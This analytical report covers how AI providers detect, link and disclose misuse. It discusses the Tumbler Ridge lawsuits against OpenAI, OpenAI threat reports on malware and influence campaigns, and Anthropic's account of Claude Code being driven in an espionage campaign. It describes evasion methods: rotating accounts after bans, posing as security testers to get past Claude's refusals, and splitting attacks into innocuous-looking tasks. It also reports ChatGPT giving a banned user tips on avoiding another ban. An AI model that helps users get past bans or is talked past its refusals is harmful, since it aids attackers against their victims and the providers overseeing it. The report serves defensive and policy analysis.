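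The press reports give no date for many of the exchanges they quote. This is a serious gap because a passage is evidence about the decision not to refer if it dates from May 2025, but about what OpenAI missed later if it dates from November. Readers who treat the excerpts as one long conversation will probably think the reviewers knew more than they did.

Labels can also mislead. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", while OpenAI gave the category as "furtherance of violent activities". The word "planning" seems to conflict with the reviewers' conclusion, but a category can cover many kinds of behaviour, and its name doesn't prove what this user did. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT's last message came on the day of the attack, in a conversation whose title referred to a school shooting. ChatGPT normally generates these titles. If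 it generated this one, the title shows how the software summarised the conversation and is only indirect evidence of what she typed.

The 1,800 refusals OpenAI reported are evidence that ChatGPT often turned her down, but they also mean that OpenAI's software repeatedly treated what she wrote as unacceptable. The reported total doesn't separate the two accounts. If even a few hundred refusals came from the second, OpenAI had plenty of reason to look at that account without knowing whose it was.

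### What could have linked the accounts

O'Leary disclosed that OpenAI has a system for finding people who repeatedly break its policies, including users who "seek to create a new account" after OpenAI bans them for violent activity. She acknowledged that the system had missed the second account. She promised to strengthen it, prioritize the highest-risk offenders, and periodically review the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence.

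Her letter doesn't say which signals the system compares, what its success rate is, whether any classifier had independently flagged the second account, or when Van Rootselaar opened that account. An outsider would need this information to judge the failure.

Published descriptions differ on when the shooter opened the second account. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she set it up after the ban. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026), by Lee, a Canadian lawyer, says that a second account "stayed active", which suggests that it already existed. O'Leary wrote only that the shooter "had used" one. The date matters because a system that checks new sign-ups against a list of banned users could catch an account opened in July but would miss one opened in March. To find the older account, OpenAI would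 have had to search its existing accounts on the day of the ban.

Several signals could have linked the two accounts before anyone outside OpenAI knew her name. The best were probably her device and home internet connection, since an 18-year-old living with her family is likely to use the same ones before and after a ban. Her mother and brother would have shared the connection, so a network address alone could have pointed to any of the three, but a device identifier could have told them apart. A reused phone number or payment card would also have been strong evidence. An email address is much weaker, since anyone can open a new one in minutes. OpenAI has not said which of these details the accounts had in common, and she may have changed some of them on purpose.

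The chats also contained signals. In one exchange that Johnson quotes, ChatGPT addressed her by a short form of her first name. Thousands of users share that name, so it could only have supported a match found by other means. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), which relays an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, reports that ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding another ban. If she asked for them, she revealed to ChatGPT that OpenAI had banned her before, which would have been a much better clue than her name. A classifier for such remarks could have sent the account to a reviewer, who would then have had a reason to search for the earlier one.

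It is less clear why a name made the difference. Perhaps only the second account contained her real name. Perhaps both did, but OpenAI's system did not compare names because so many people share them. Or perhaps the news coverage supplied other details, such as her age and home town, that staff could use to search by hand. OpenAI could not have made this match in June 2025 in the first case, but in the second it could have if it had chosen to compare names.

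Having a name also makes a wider search worthwhile. After a mass killing, staff can check every account that might belong to one person, and looking at twenty and discarding nineteen does little harm. A system that runs all year against every banned user needs stricter matching, because its false matches would add up. People who share a house or a computer with a banned user would be the most likely to be wrongly matched.

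The harm from a false match depends on what OpenAI does with matching accounts. If it automatically closed them or reported them to the police, a false match could do real damage. If a match only moved the account up the queue for human review, the innocent person would lose some privacy but keep the account. For users banned over violence, a loose matching rule followed by human review seems the better choice, since there are presumably far fewer of them than people banned for spam.

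### Linking, referring and retaining

People who discuss the case often conflate several possible failures that have different remedies. The first was OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to refer the account. Its classifier had already flagged the account, and a person had read the material. Better linking of accounts would not have changed that decision unless the second account already existed and contained something worse.

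The failure to link the two accounts came afterwards, and how much it mattered depends on the rule for referring users to the police. If OpenAI had found the second account in September 2025, closing it would have interrupted her use of ChatGPT, perhaps briefly. The police would have learned of it only if OpenAI had also decided that the new chats, read together with the old ones, met its threshold for referral. They might well have met it, because a user who returns after a ban and continues with the same subject is more worrying than one who wrote about it for a few days and stopped.

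OpenAI may also have failed to detect the second account by its content, which might have justified a review even if no signal had connected the account to the banned user. OpenAI's promise to reassess its automated thresholds is at least consistent with this account never having reached one.

Retention seems to have worked, since lawyers had access in late 2026 to chats from the spring of 2025, more than a year after OpenAI had closed the account they probably came from. ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, and for part of 2025 a court order in a copyright case made OpenAI keep even deleted ones. The shooter may still have deleted some chats that nobody can now recover. But nothing in the public record suggests that a longer retention period would have helped to prevent the attack, or that investigators lacked the main evidence afterwards, so Tumbler Ridge does not support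 keeping everybody's chats for longer.

### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold required credible and imminent planning. O’Leary wrote that the company had since refined its criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and that the mental health and behavioural experts now help it assess difficult cases. Reviewers can refer a user who has not discussed the "target, means, and timing" of an attack if other signs suggest violence may be close. OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact.

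In April, NPR (2026) quoted a new statement of the policy, under which OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The new wording keeps both adjectives but replaces "planning" with "risk". This could be a large change in practice, but it is hard to tell from outside because the wording doesn't specify how likely or how near the violence has to be. OpenAI promised more transparency about its reports to the police. Publishing the number of referrals each year, and the share that police thought worth following up, would be a good start.

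The best argument for a lower threshold is that police have information the provider lacks. They can compare a name with earlier calls to the same address, firearms records or a warning from a school, so a conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer in San Francisco may look urgent to an officer who knows the family. The old test also depended on details, such as a date and a place, that a dangerous person has little reason to type into a chatbot. OpenAI has in effect accepted this point, yet its December motion relies on the fact that she never mentioned the school. That fact may be a good answer to a negligence claim, where it can matter whether a company could have foreseen harm to these particular victims, but it is a weak defence of the old threshold.

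The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI's investigators wanted to refer the account to the police. If that is true, others overruled the people who had read the chats most closely. OpenAI denies that commercial motives were involved.

But very few people who write about violence commit it. Novelists write about it, and so do people with intrusive thoughts that frighten them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of the users later attack someone. Referring every banned account to the police would then report 1,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. Some would be teenagers in distress, for whom a visit from armed officers could be dangerous. Others might stop telling anyone what they were thinking. Police would also have less time for each report and could miss the useful one.

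Voluntary disclosure also raises a constitutional concern. Canadian police generally need a judge's authorisation to obtain private data from a company, but they can skip that step when a provider volunteers chats, and wider criteria for disclosure make this more frequent. OpenAI also operates in countries where many users have good reason to fear the police, so a rule designed for disclosure to the RCMP may work badly there.

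The case for a lower threshold is strongest for accounts like the first one, which a person had already read and judged bad enough to close. Most of the loss of privacy had already happened, and reviewers can read only so many accounts, which limits how many fall into this group. The case is much weaker for accounts that only a classifier has flagged. A referral in June 2025 might still have changed nothing. The police would have had eight months before the shooting, but possibly no crime to investigate, and the court filings can't show what they would have done.

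Lawsuits may push providers to report too many users. A company can face dozens of claims for failing to report a future killer, but will rarely face any for reporting a harmless user. If the plaintiffs win, the cautious choice for every provider will be to refer borderline cases to the police and let them decide which ones are real threats.

### How the chats reached police, reporters and the court

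OpenAI gave the RCMP information about both accounts after the attack. The RCMP were also examining electronic devices and online activity, which could have led them to the same chats independently. Lee sets out the powers Canadian police have when a company doesn't volunteer its records. An officer who reasonably suspects an offence can, without a judge's approval, issue a preservation demand that requires the company to keep specified data. To obtain the data, police then apply to a judge or justice for a production order, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed an offence and that the data will provide evidence of it. They can also get a warrant to search a phone or laptop.

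Police can use each of these powers only if they already have an offence and a person or company in view. Before February 2026 the RCMP had no evident reason to ask OpenAI about this user, so her chats were likely to reach them only through a referral. Lee notes that orders addressed to a foreign company also take longer.

Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. The Supreme Court of Canada has held that it can cover text messages on someone else's phone, and that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses. Lee thinks there is a strong argument that it also covers chatbot conversations, but knows of no Canadian appeal court that has directly decided this. Because section 8 applies to searches by the state, OpenAI can compare two accounts' IP addresses on its own, but police will generally need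 a judge's authorization to link an address to a person.

The provincial government had less success than the police. In September, Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner was reportedly also seeking the logs and OpenAI's records of its decision not to report.

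Mother Jones described the conversations earlier, in articles published in September and November, the second of which quoted several unnamed sources. Readers could not check these accounts against the original chats at the time. The plaintiffs also had the chats and quoted them in court filings, which remained partly redacted while OpenAI asked for the logs to stay sealed.

Corley refused a blanket seal because, according to the Canadian Press, she found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual access to court records. OpenAI had pointed to the RCMP investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy. OpenAI had also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province wanted the logs released and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest. Earlier press coverage had already made many of the messages public, which also counted against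 OpenAI.

OpenAI's remaining argument concerned the US Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when certain service providers may disclose the contents of users' communications. Corley held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act is hard to apply here because Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind, where a company carries or stores messages between people, while a ChatGPT user writes to the company's own software.

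If the Act applies, people suing in a civil case generally can't force a provider to hand over the contents of messages and have to seek them from the user. If it doesn't, they can ask the provider directly, and the provider has more freedom to share chats with others voluntarily. Corley decided only that one company had not proved its point in a dispute over sealing, which doesn't settle the matter for every chatbot.

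Lee takes the ruling as a sign that a company's privacy arguments give users little protection once a court is involved. That seems a little too strong. The user was dead, no relative or official had spoken up for her privacy, and her conversations were the central evidence in the case. A living user with a lawyer could make arguments that Corley never had to consider.

Corley granted the plaintiffs' request for narrow redactions of practical guidance on explosives and other weapons. Lee adds that some names also stay hidden for safety. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley declined because ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor were central to the lawsuits. The weapons redactions are easy to justify, but they cover the passages that would best show how much practical help ChatGPT gave. The court may see those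 passages under seal, but the public will have to rely on descriptions from the two sides.

### The Palisades fire evidence

Prosecutors in Los Angeles used ChatGPT records differently in the case against Jonathan Rinderknecht, which went to trial in 2026. They accused him of lighting a fire on New Year's Day 2025 that smouldered for a week and then became the Palisades fire, which killed twelve people. He pleaded not guilty. The US Justice Department announced the charge in October 2025 and said investigators had collected evidence from his digital devices, including an image of a burning city he had made with ChatGPT. Prosecutors offered the image as a sign of his state of mind. They also cited a question he had asked ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire, as a sign that he was preparing an innocent explanation.

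Those investigators already had a suspect, so they did not need to link unknown accounts. They wanted evidence of intent from the chats, but both items could have innocent explanations, since people make pictures of disasters for many reasons and an innocent smoker might ask the same question. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, nobody disputes who carried out the attack. The plaintiffs are trying to prove what OpenAI knew, so they need its classifier flags, its reviewers' notes and any recommendation to call the police, none of which a search of the shooter's phone could have produced.

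## Malware and influence campaigns on ChatGPT

In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, a judge ordered OpenAI to disclose its records. Outsiders usually have only threat reports, in which a provider describes selected cases of misuse that it found and stopped. Three OpenAI reports describe people who hid their identities or spread their work across many accounts: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), a second report with the same title (October 2025), and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026).

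| Case | Accounts | Dates of the activity | How OpenAI found it | Basis for linkage | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeCreep malware (June 2025) | A "cluster", no number | None given | A "scaled cyber abuse detection process" | Not stated | "Appeared to be" one Russian-speaking actor |
| Russian-language malware (October 2025) | A "small number" | None given | Not stated | The same code in several conversations; posts on Telegram | OpenAI "assessed" that one operator ran the accounts |
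| Korean-language malware (October 2025) | A "cluster", no number | None given | Not stated | Language, working hours, overlap with a security firm's report | No attribution |
| Chinese-language phishing (October 2025) | A "cluster", no number | None given | Not stated | An email address in at least one case; malware code; choice of targets | "Overlapped" with two known groups |
| "Cyber special operations" (February 2026) | One | October 2025 for one campaign; otherwise few | Not stated | Not stated for the user's tie to the police | "Associated with Chinese law enforcement" |

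Because the dates are missing, nobody outside OpenAI can work out the discovery lag in the four malware and phishing cases, or tell how much of the activity happened before the company noticed.

### ScopeCreep

ScopeCreep was malware inside a fake copy of a popular tool that draws a crosshair on screen for video game players. The malware's developer put the copy in a public code repository, where players could download it by mistake. Once running, the malware fetched more files, stole passwords and login sessions from the browser, and alerted its operator to each new victim.

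According to OpenAI, the developer signed up for ChatGPT with a temporary email address, had one conversation about one small improvement to the program, then abandoned the account and opened another. Most of the requests look ordinary when read separately.

| Request to ChatGPT | Innocent reason for asking | Probable role in ScopeCreep |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing web request | Almost any app makes web requests | Contacting the attacker's server |
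| Send messages through Telegram | Many firms send themselves automatic alerts | Reporting new victims |
| Move a small web server to sturdier software | A routine step before launching a website | Running the attacker's server |
| Change antivirus settings from within a program | IT departments automate such changes | Keeping the malware from being scanned |

The antivirus request is the most suspicious of the four. The wording of the others may also have been suspicious, since OpenAI's summary of one mentions an alert when a new victim is compromised. A prompt that mentioned victims would have justified closing that account, but a reviewer could not have learned from it what the rest of the program did, how long the developer had been working on it, or which other accounts had contributed to it.

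The developer could get a new email address in seconds but had to keep submitting code from the same program. To get help with a bug, they pasted in the surrounding code, which would often contain earlier changes. An investigator can therefore search other accounts for the same unusual function names, mistakes or server address. OpenAI wrote that the pasted code and error messages gave it "unique insight" into the developer's tools and live command and control infrastructure, the servers an attacker uses to direct infected machines.

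Investigators can also put successive versions of a program in order. If one conversation ends with a new feature and another begins with that feature already in place, the second probably came later, and the timestamps can confirm it. A feature that is already in place when it first appears in the records suggests either that the developer wrote it without ChatGPT or that investigators have missed an account. OpenAI wrote that it had banned all the accounts associated with ScopeCreep, but readers can't check from what it published whether it found them all.

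Code can produce false matches too. Suppose the developer owned 50 of a provider's 100 million accounts, and 25 of them contained the address of the malware's server. If one in ten million unrelated accounts also contained it, a search for the address would return those 25 accounts and about 10 belonging to other people.

Those other people might well be defenders. Some ScopeCreep samples turned up on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. A security researcher or a worried victim could paste part of a sample into ChatGPT and ask what it does. The request helps to distinguish them from the developer, who would want help making the code work rather than an explanation of it. Dates help more, because a user who had the code before it appeared anywhere in public was probably the developer or somebody close to them.

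The search would also miss 25 of the developer's accounts, whose snippets didn't contain the address. Investigators could look for those by searching for other distinctive code from the accounts they had found. Timing might also help. If activity on one account stops at 9:40 and someone opens another at 9:50 to work on the same function, the short gap supports the match. The gap alone is very weak evidence, because many people join a large service in any ten minutes.

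Investigators can use network records to link accounts with dissimilar content. In the same June report, OpenAI described accounts that used infrastructure related to Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two hacking groups that others had publicly attributed to China. Some of the users researched organisations and technical topics, while others set up servers and wrote software. The activity came from the same networks, though the prompts alone would have given little reason to group the accounts.

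OpenAI did not explain which of these methods it used on ScopeCreep. The "scaled" process it credited may have linked the accounts automatically, or it may have flagged one conversation that staff then used to find the other accounts. The difference matters for judging whether the company could catch a more careful developer.

The developers' habit of abandoning accounts may have helped the investigators. Chats in an abandoned account stay in storage, whereas deleted or temporary chats would normally have been erased within about 30 days.

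OpenAI got the hosting company to take down the repository, and saw no evidence that the malware had spread widely. It said it caught the threat quickly, in what looked like its early stages, but gave no dates to support this.

### Same code and same hours

OpenAI's October report describes two malware clusters whose operators divided their work differently. The Russian-language operator used a small number of accounts and returned to the same code across conversations. OpenAI took this as a sign of ongoing development, since someone just trying out ChatGPT would have less reason to return repeatedly to one program.

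This operator used short-lived rented servers and proxies, which pass on a user's traffic and hide its origin, so network addresses would have been unreliable evidence. OpenAI also saw the actors post evidence of their activity in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, and used those posts to connect the accounts with criminal groups. It did not explain how it knew that the people posting were the ones using ChatGPT. Posted code or screenshots that matched a stored chat would be strong evidence of that, much stronger than a boast about similar activity.

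The Korean-language operators gave each account its own job. One account might convert browser extensions while another set up a private network on Windows. Comparing code would probably have linked few of these accounts, but many were active during the same short periods. That pattern is suggestive, but a software company whose employees each work on their own project could also produce it.

OpenAI also found overlaps with a report by Trellix, a security firm, on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. The working hours fitted the UTC+8 and UTC+9 time zones. This is limited evidence of North Korean origin, because South Korea is also in UTC+9 and most people who use ChatGPT in Korean are presumably South Korean. OpenAI called the evidence consistent with what the security industry knows of North Korean hackers but said it could not independently attribute the activity. It also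 found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaigns Trellix described.

Many of the individual requests in these cases seemed legitimate, and OpenAI said it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This approach is sensible, but it requires keeping and comparing the chats of many people who turn out to be ordinary programmers.

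### An email address that also sent phishing

The Chinese-language cluster in the October report developed malware and drafted phishing emails, which trick the recipient into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. The drafts were short and polite, and claimed to come from academics, companies or conference organisers. A real conference organiser might ask ChatGPT for the same thing, so the drafts alone left considerable doubt about their purpose.

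But OpenAI said that in at least one case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages. Whoever opened the account seems to have had access to a mailbox used in an attack, which makes the polite drafts look like preparation for phishing.

Security firms make such matches possible by publishing indicators of compromise, technical traces such as domains or network addresses that let others recognise the same attacker. *Phish and Chips*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint, covers spying against Taiwan's semiconductor industry. For a group Proofpoint calls UNK_DropPitch, it lists two sender addresses, first seen in April and May 2025, along with domains and servers. A provider can search its sign-up records for every item on such a list. OpenAI named UNK_DropPitch among the groups that overlapped with its cluster, but did not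 disclose which address had matched or who had reported it.

An exact email match can mislead, although few unrelated people will have used the same mailbox. Proofpoint found that UNK_DropPitch sent its messages from addresses it owned, while another group, UNK_FistBump, probably used hacked accounts at Taiwanese universities. A provider that searched for one of those university addresses might find the ChatGPT account of the student whose mailbox the hackers took over.

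Servers are harder to interpret. Proofpoint noticed that several servers used by UNK_DropPitch had names based on a character in the television series *Mr. Robot*, and it found more by searching for similar names. One of these had a security certificate previously seen on servers for malware used by Chinese state hackers. Proofpoint could not determine whether the groups shared malware or had only got their servers from the same source, so matching a ChatGPT user to that certificate would not have identified a particular group.

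For the rest of the cluster, OpenAI relied on less direct evidence. The users were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American academics and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Some of their code, written in Go, also resembled known malware. OpenAI said one firm tracks this malware as GOVERSHELL and another as HealthKick. But Volexity, the security firm that tracks the group as UTA0388, considers them different programs, according to The Hacker News (2025). It regards GOVERSHELL, written in Go, as the successor to HealthKick, which was written in C++. OpenAI's code evidence therefore seems to fit GOVERSHELL better.

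Volexity's timeline could also help show how much ChatGPT contributed. Volexity identified five versions of the malware, first seen between April and September 2025. The one from mid-July communicated over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between a program and a server. The ChatGPT users asked for help moving from plain WebSockets to encrypted ones. If they asked before mid-July, ChatGPT may have helped build that version, but if they asked in August, they were more likely improving malware that already worked. OpenAI presumably has the timestamps of these requests, but it did not publish them.

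Volexity suspected that the attackers were using a language model but could not settle the question from the emails alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* lists some of the reasons for the suspicion, including invented institutions and messages that mixed English, Mandarin and German. Volexity considered the evidence strong as a whole, though no single item proved that the attackers had used a model. OpenAI's records helped because they showed people asking ChatGPT for similar emails.

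Neither company established whether the attackers had automated their phishing. Volexity had medium confidence that software generated and sent some messages with little or no human oversight. OpenAI saw the users research how to automate mass phishing through DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but could not confirm whether they did so or which model they used. If they did automate it, the best records are probably on their own machines or with another provider.

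### Matching text to public posts

People who run influence campaigns want the public to see what they write, so a provider can search the web for text its model produced. OpenAI did this with accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. ChatGPT wrote seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

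This kind of match connects a chat to a post, but it doesn't show who controls the account. The X accounts had no declared connection to Rybar and sometimes posted material that ChatGPT had not written. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets had reached the accounts. Rybar might run the accounts itself, supply them with text for money, or pass text to sympathisers.

In a June 2025 case, OpenAI counted 220 ChatGPT-written comments attacking Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist. The TikTok video they were meant for displayed 199 comments, and OpenAI inferred that ChatGPT had written most of those. That may well be right, but comparing totals gives weaker evidence than comparing texts, since the operators may not have posted all 220.

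Content can also link users in different countries. One campaign in the February report defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The activity very likely came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, among other places, so shared devices or home networks would have been little help in linking the users. But a Russian-speaking user edited an article on 26 October 2025, a website published it the next day, and another user in the campaign generated a Facebook comment that pointed readers to it. The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help with instructions on running the operation, and a Russian speaker asked it to translate a different set of instructions, apparently addressed to a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

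Sometimes the first clue comes from the platform where the posts appear. OpenAI credited Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, with providing the lead on a Chinese campaign in its June 2025 report and on a Russian one in its February 2026 report. Meta could see the fake accounts and OpenAI could see the drafting, so each had records the other lacked.

### "Cyber special operations"

The longest case in the February report involved much less text of this kind. The posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. OpenAI had banned one ChatGPT account, and CyberScoop gives the same number. The account's user regularly asked for help editing status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad.

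In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. Five of the plan's six parts would attack her or stir up anger in Japan, on issues such as immigration, the cost of living and American tariffs. The sixth would spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia, a Chinese region whose human rights record she had criticised. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report that covered the five hostile parts but not Inner Mongolia. OpenAI inferred that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

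It then compared this and other claims by the user with what anyone could find online.

| The user's claim | Public trace | What OpenAI could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| The operation launched hashtags against Takaichi | One of the hashtags, with matching memes, on several platforms from late October | The full extent, since platforms had probably removed some accounts |
| Teams built a website exposing more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same unusual title, which OpenAI had tied to a Chinese campaign in May 2024 | The effect on the people it named |
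| Operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | Fake obituaries in August 2023, which Voice of America reported that October | Who ran an X account that posted one |
| Mass complaints led X to restrict the dissident Hui Bo's account | The account was restricted in November 2025, and impostors appeared in searches | Whether anybody had sent the complaints |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | None reported | Whether it happened |

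The Takaichi evidence is the strongest because of its timing. OpenAI had a record of the plan about two weeks before the earliest dated posts OpenAI described, from 27 October. Those posts used a rare hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" and covered two of the planned subjects, her alleged far-right links and the tariffs. An outsider could have copied the hashtag into a boastful report afterwards, but would have had trouble predicting the campaign. The plan was in a refused request, so a provider that logged only successful answers would have lost this evidence.

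The older claims are less convincing. Voice of America described the fake obituaries in 2023, and OpenAI exposed the website in 2024. OpenAI gave no dates for the prompts that mention them, so readers can't rule out that the user was repeating published information.

One public account connected the new campaign to an older one. It posted tweets with the Takaichi hashtag in November 2025. Its only earlier activity, in January, was a burst of insults against a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The ChatGPT user had described attacks on both. This supports the idea that the same people worked on several campaigns, though the evidence is a single account.

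OpenAI's estimate of the campaign's size depends much more on what the user claimed. The user wrote of 300 operators in their own province and similar teams in others, and OpenAI inferred that the campaign had at least hundreds of staff nationwide. People who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, but the same reports also contained embarrassing figures. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments, and platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Somebody inventing a success story would probably have left these figures out. Their inclusion makes the reports more believable as internal documents, but it doesn't verify the staffing figure.

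The public traces were tiny by comparison. The most popular Takaichi meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. These traces are good evidence that a campaign existed, but not that hundreds of people worked on it. OpenAI wrote that the wider effort "appears to be" large-scale and sustained. That is easier to defend than the unqualified version that Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, gave reporters, as described in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

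OpenAI also didn't explain how it connected the user to the police. The status reports described the work of public security officers, but a contractor might edit such documents too. OpenAI was more explicit in its June 2025 report, where it said it had no independent evidence for a user's claim to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department. It may have had better evidence in the later case, perhaps from sign-up or network records that it preferred not to reveal, but readers can't check the connection themselves.

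OpenAI probably never had most of the campaign's records. The user wrote that teams in their province had experimented with models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, but its logs suggest that ChatGPT was used mainly to edit paperwork. Paperwork can be more informative than propaganda, since it may reveal targets, methods and staffing that no public post would mention.

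Operators kept sharing internal reporting, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, discusses in both a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's (2026) *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI concluded the centre's local employees did their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians. If one of them had used ChatGPT for the job, an investigator could have correctly linked that account to the campaign but wrongly treated its owner as a propagandist.

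## Network intrusions run through Claude

In the "cyber special operations" case, ChatGPT mostly edited status reports, so OpenAI's logs contained descriptions of a campaign that people carried out elsewhere. When a hacker uses Claude as an agent, the provider gets a much fuller record, because the model issues commands to other computers and reads their output.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

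Anthropic detected the best-known campaign of this kind in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 (for "Generative Threat Group") and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

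The operators wrote software that split each attack into small jobs and handed them to many copies of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate on its own. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators pretended to work for security firms testing defences. A person chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in, while Claude did most of the work in between.

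Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified to Congress about the campaign in December 2025. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said Anthropic detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Staff then spent ten days working out its extent. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data involved.

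This discovery lag was short enough that even a 30-day retention period would have preserved the records of the confirmed attacks, since the oldest would have been about 24 days old when the investigation ended. But it still left time for a great deal of damage. CyberInsider reports that Google later saw a criminal use a team of agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours.

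Records of the preparation may be less complete, because anything the attackers wrote without Claude never reached Anthropic. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people built the attack software and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

Klein gave several reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the probable goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose all the evidence.

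Working hours are a less reliable clue to where operators live when they use an agent, since the software can keep running after they stop working. The times when people chose targets and approved steps are better evidence than the times of all requests. Klein's published remarks don't distinguish between the two.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. Convenience seems a more likely explanation. The user whom OpenAI associated with Chinese law enforcement also used an American product for sensitive internal paperwork.

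### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at their peak numbered in the thousands and arrived at a rate of several per second. No person types that fast, so the timing is good evidence that software was sending the requests. The timing is weaker evidence for a particular percentage, because Anthropic did not define what it was counting.

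Graham described the figure more broadly to Congress, as the share of work "that previously required humans to do". Hackers have long used scanning programs to automate work that people once did by hand, so some of that share may not be due to Claude.

Anthropic also gave two examples of how long Claude and the person directing it worked. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the person worked for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the total working time was between about 1% and 14% in each example.

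None of these figures includes the time people spent building the attack software, so the estimate is best read as a rough division of labour during an attack, not as a measure of the human effort in the whole campaign. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers quickly criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and described off-the-shelf techniques they could already detect. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that other organisations had no way to tell whether the same group had attacked them. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist known as djnn complained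 that little in the report was verifiable. The article contrasted Anthropic's report with Volexity's report on UTA0388, which did include indicators.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This protects the partners and perhaps their customers, but not a small chemical firm without such an agreement. Outsiders also cannot check the findings.

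Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked instead which tasks AI had really sped up, where the model had made things up, and how often people had to intervene. Indicators of compromise would not have provided this information. A network address might help a victim confirm an attack, but it would not show whether a person or Claude had chosen each command.

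Anthropic could have supported its claims about Claude's role by publishing a redacted log of one intrusion, with a timestamp for each step and a count of the human approvals. The log would have revealed some of the attackers' methods, but Anthropic said they relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The time ranges it published are not a substitute, because readers can't tell how it chose the examples.

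Anthropic has since become more open about indicators. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists network addresses, domains or other indicators for several intrusion campaigns, but gives few dates for them, so readers usually can't work out the discovery lag.

### What an agent's records add

An agent's log includes tool calls and their results, unlike an ordinary chat record. If an agent lists the files on a server, the list normally goes back to the provider as part of the next request. An investigator can therefore follow an intrusion from one machine to the next and identify victims, even if the attacker never described the plan.

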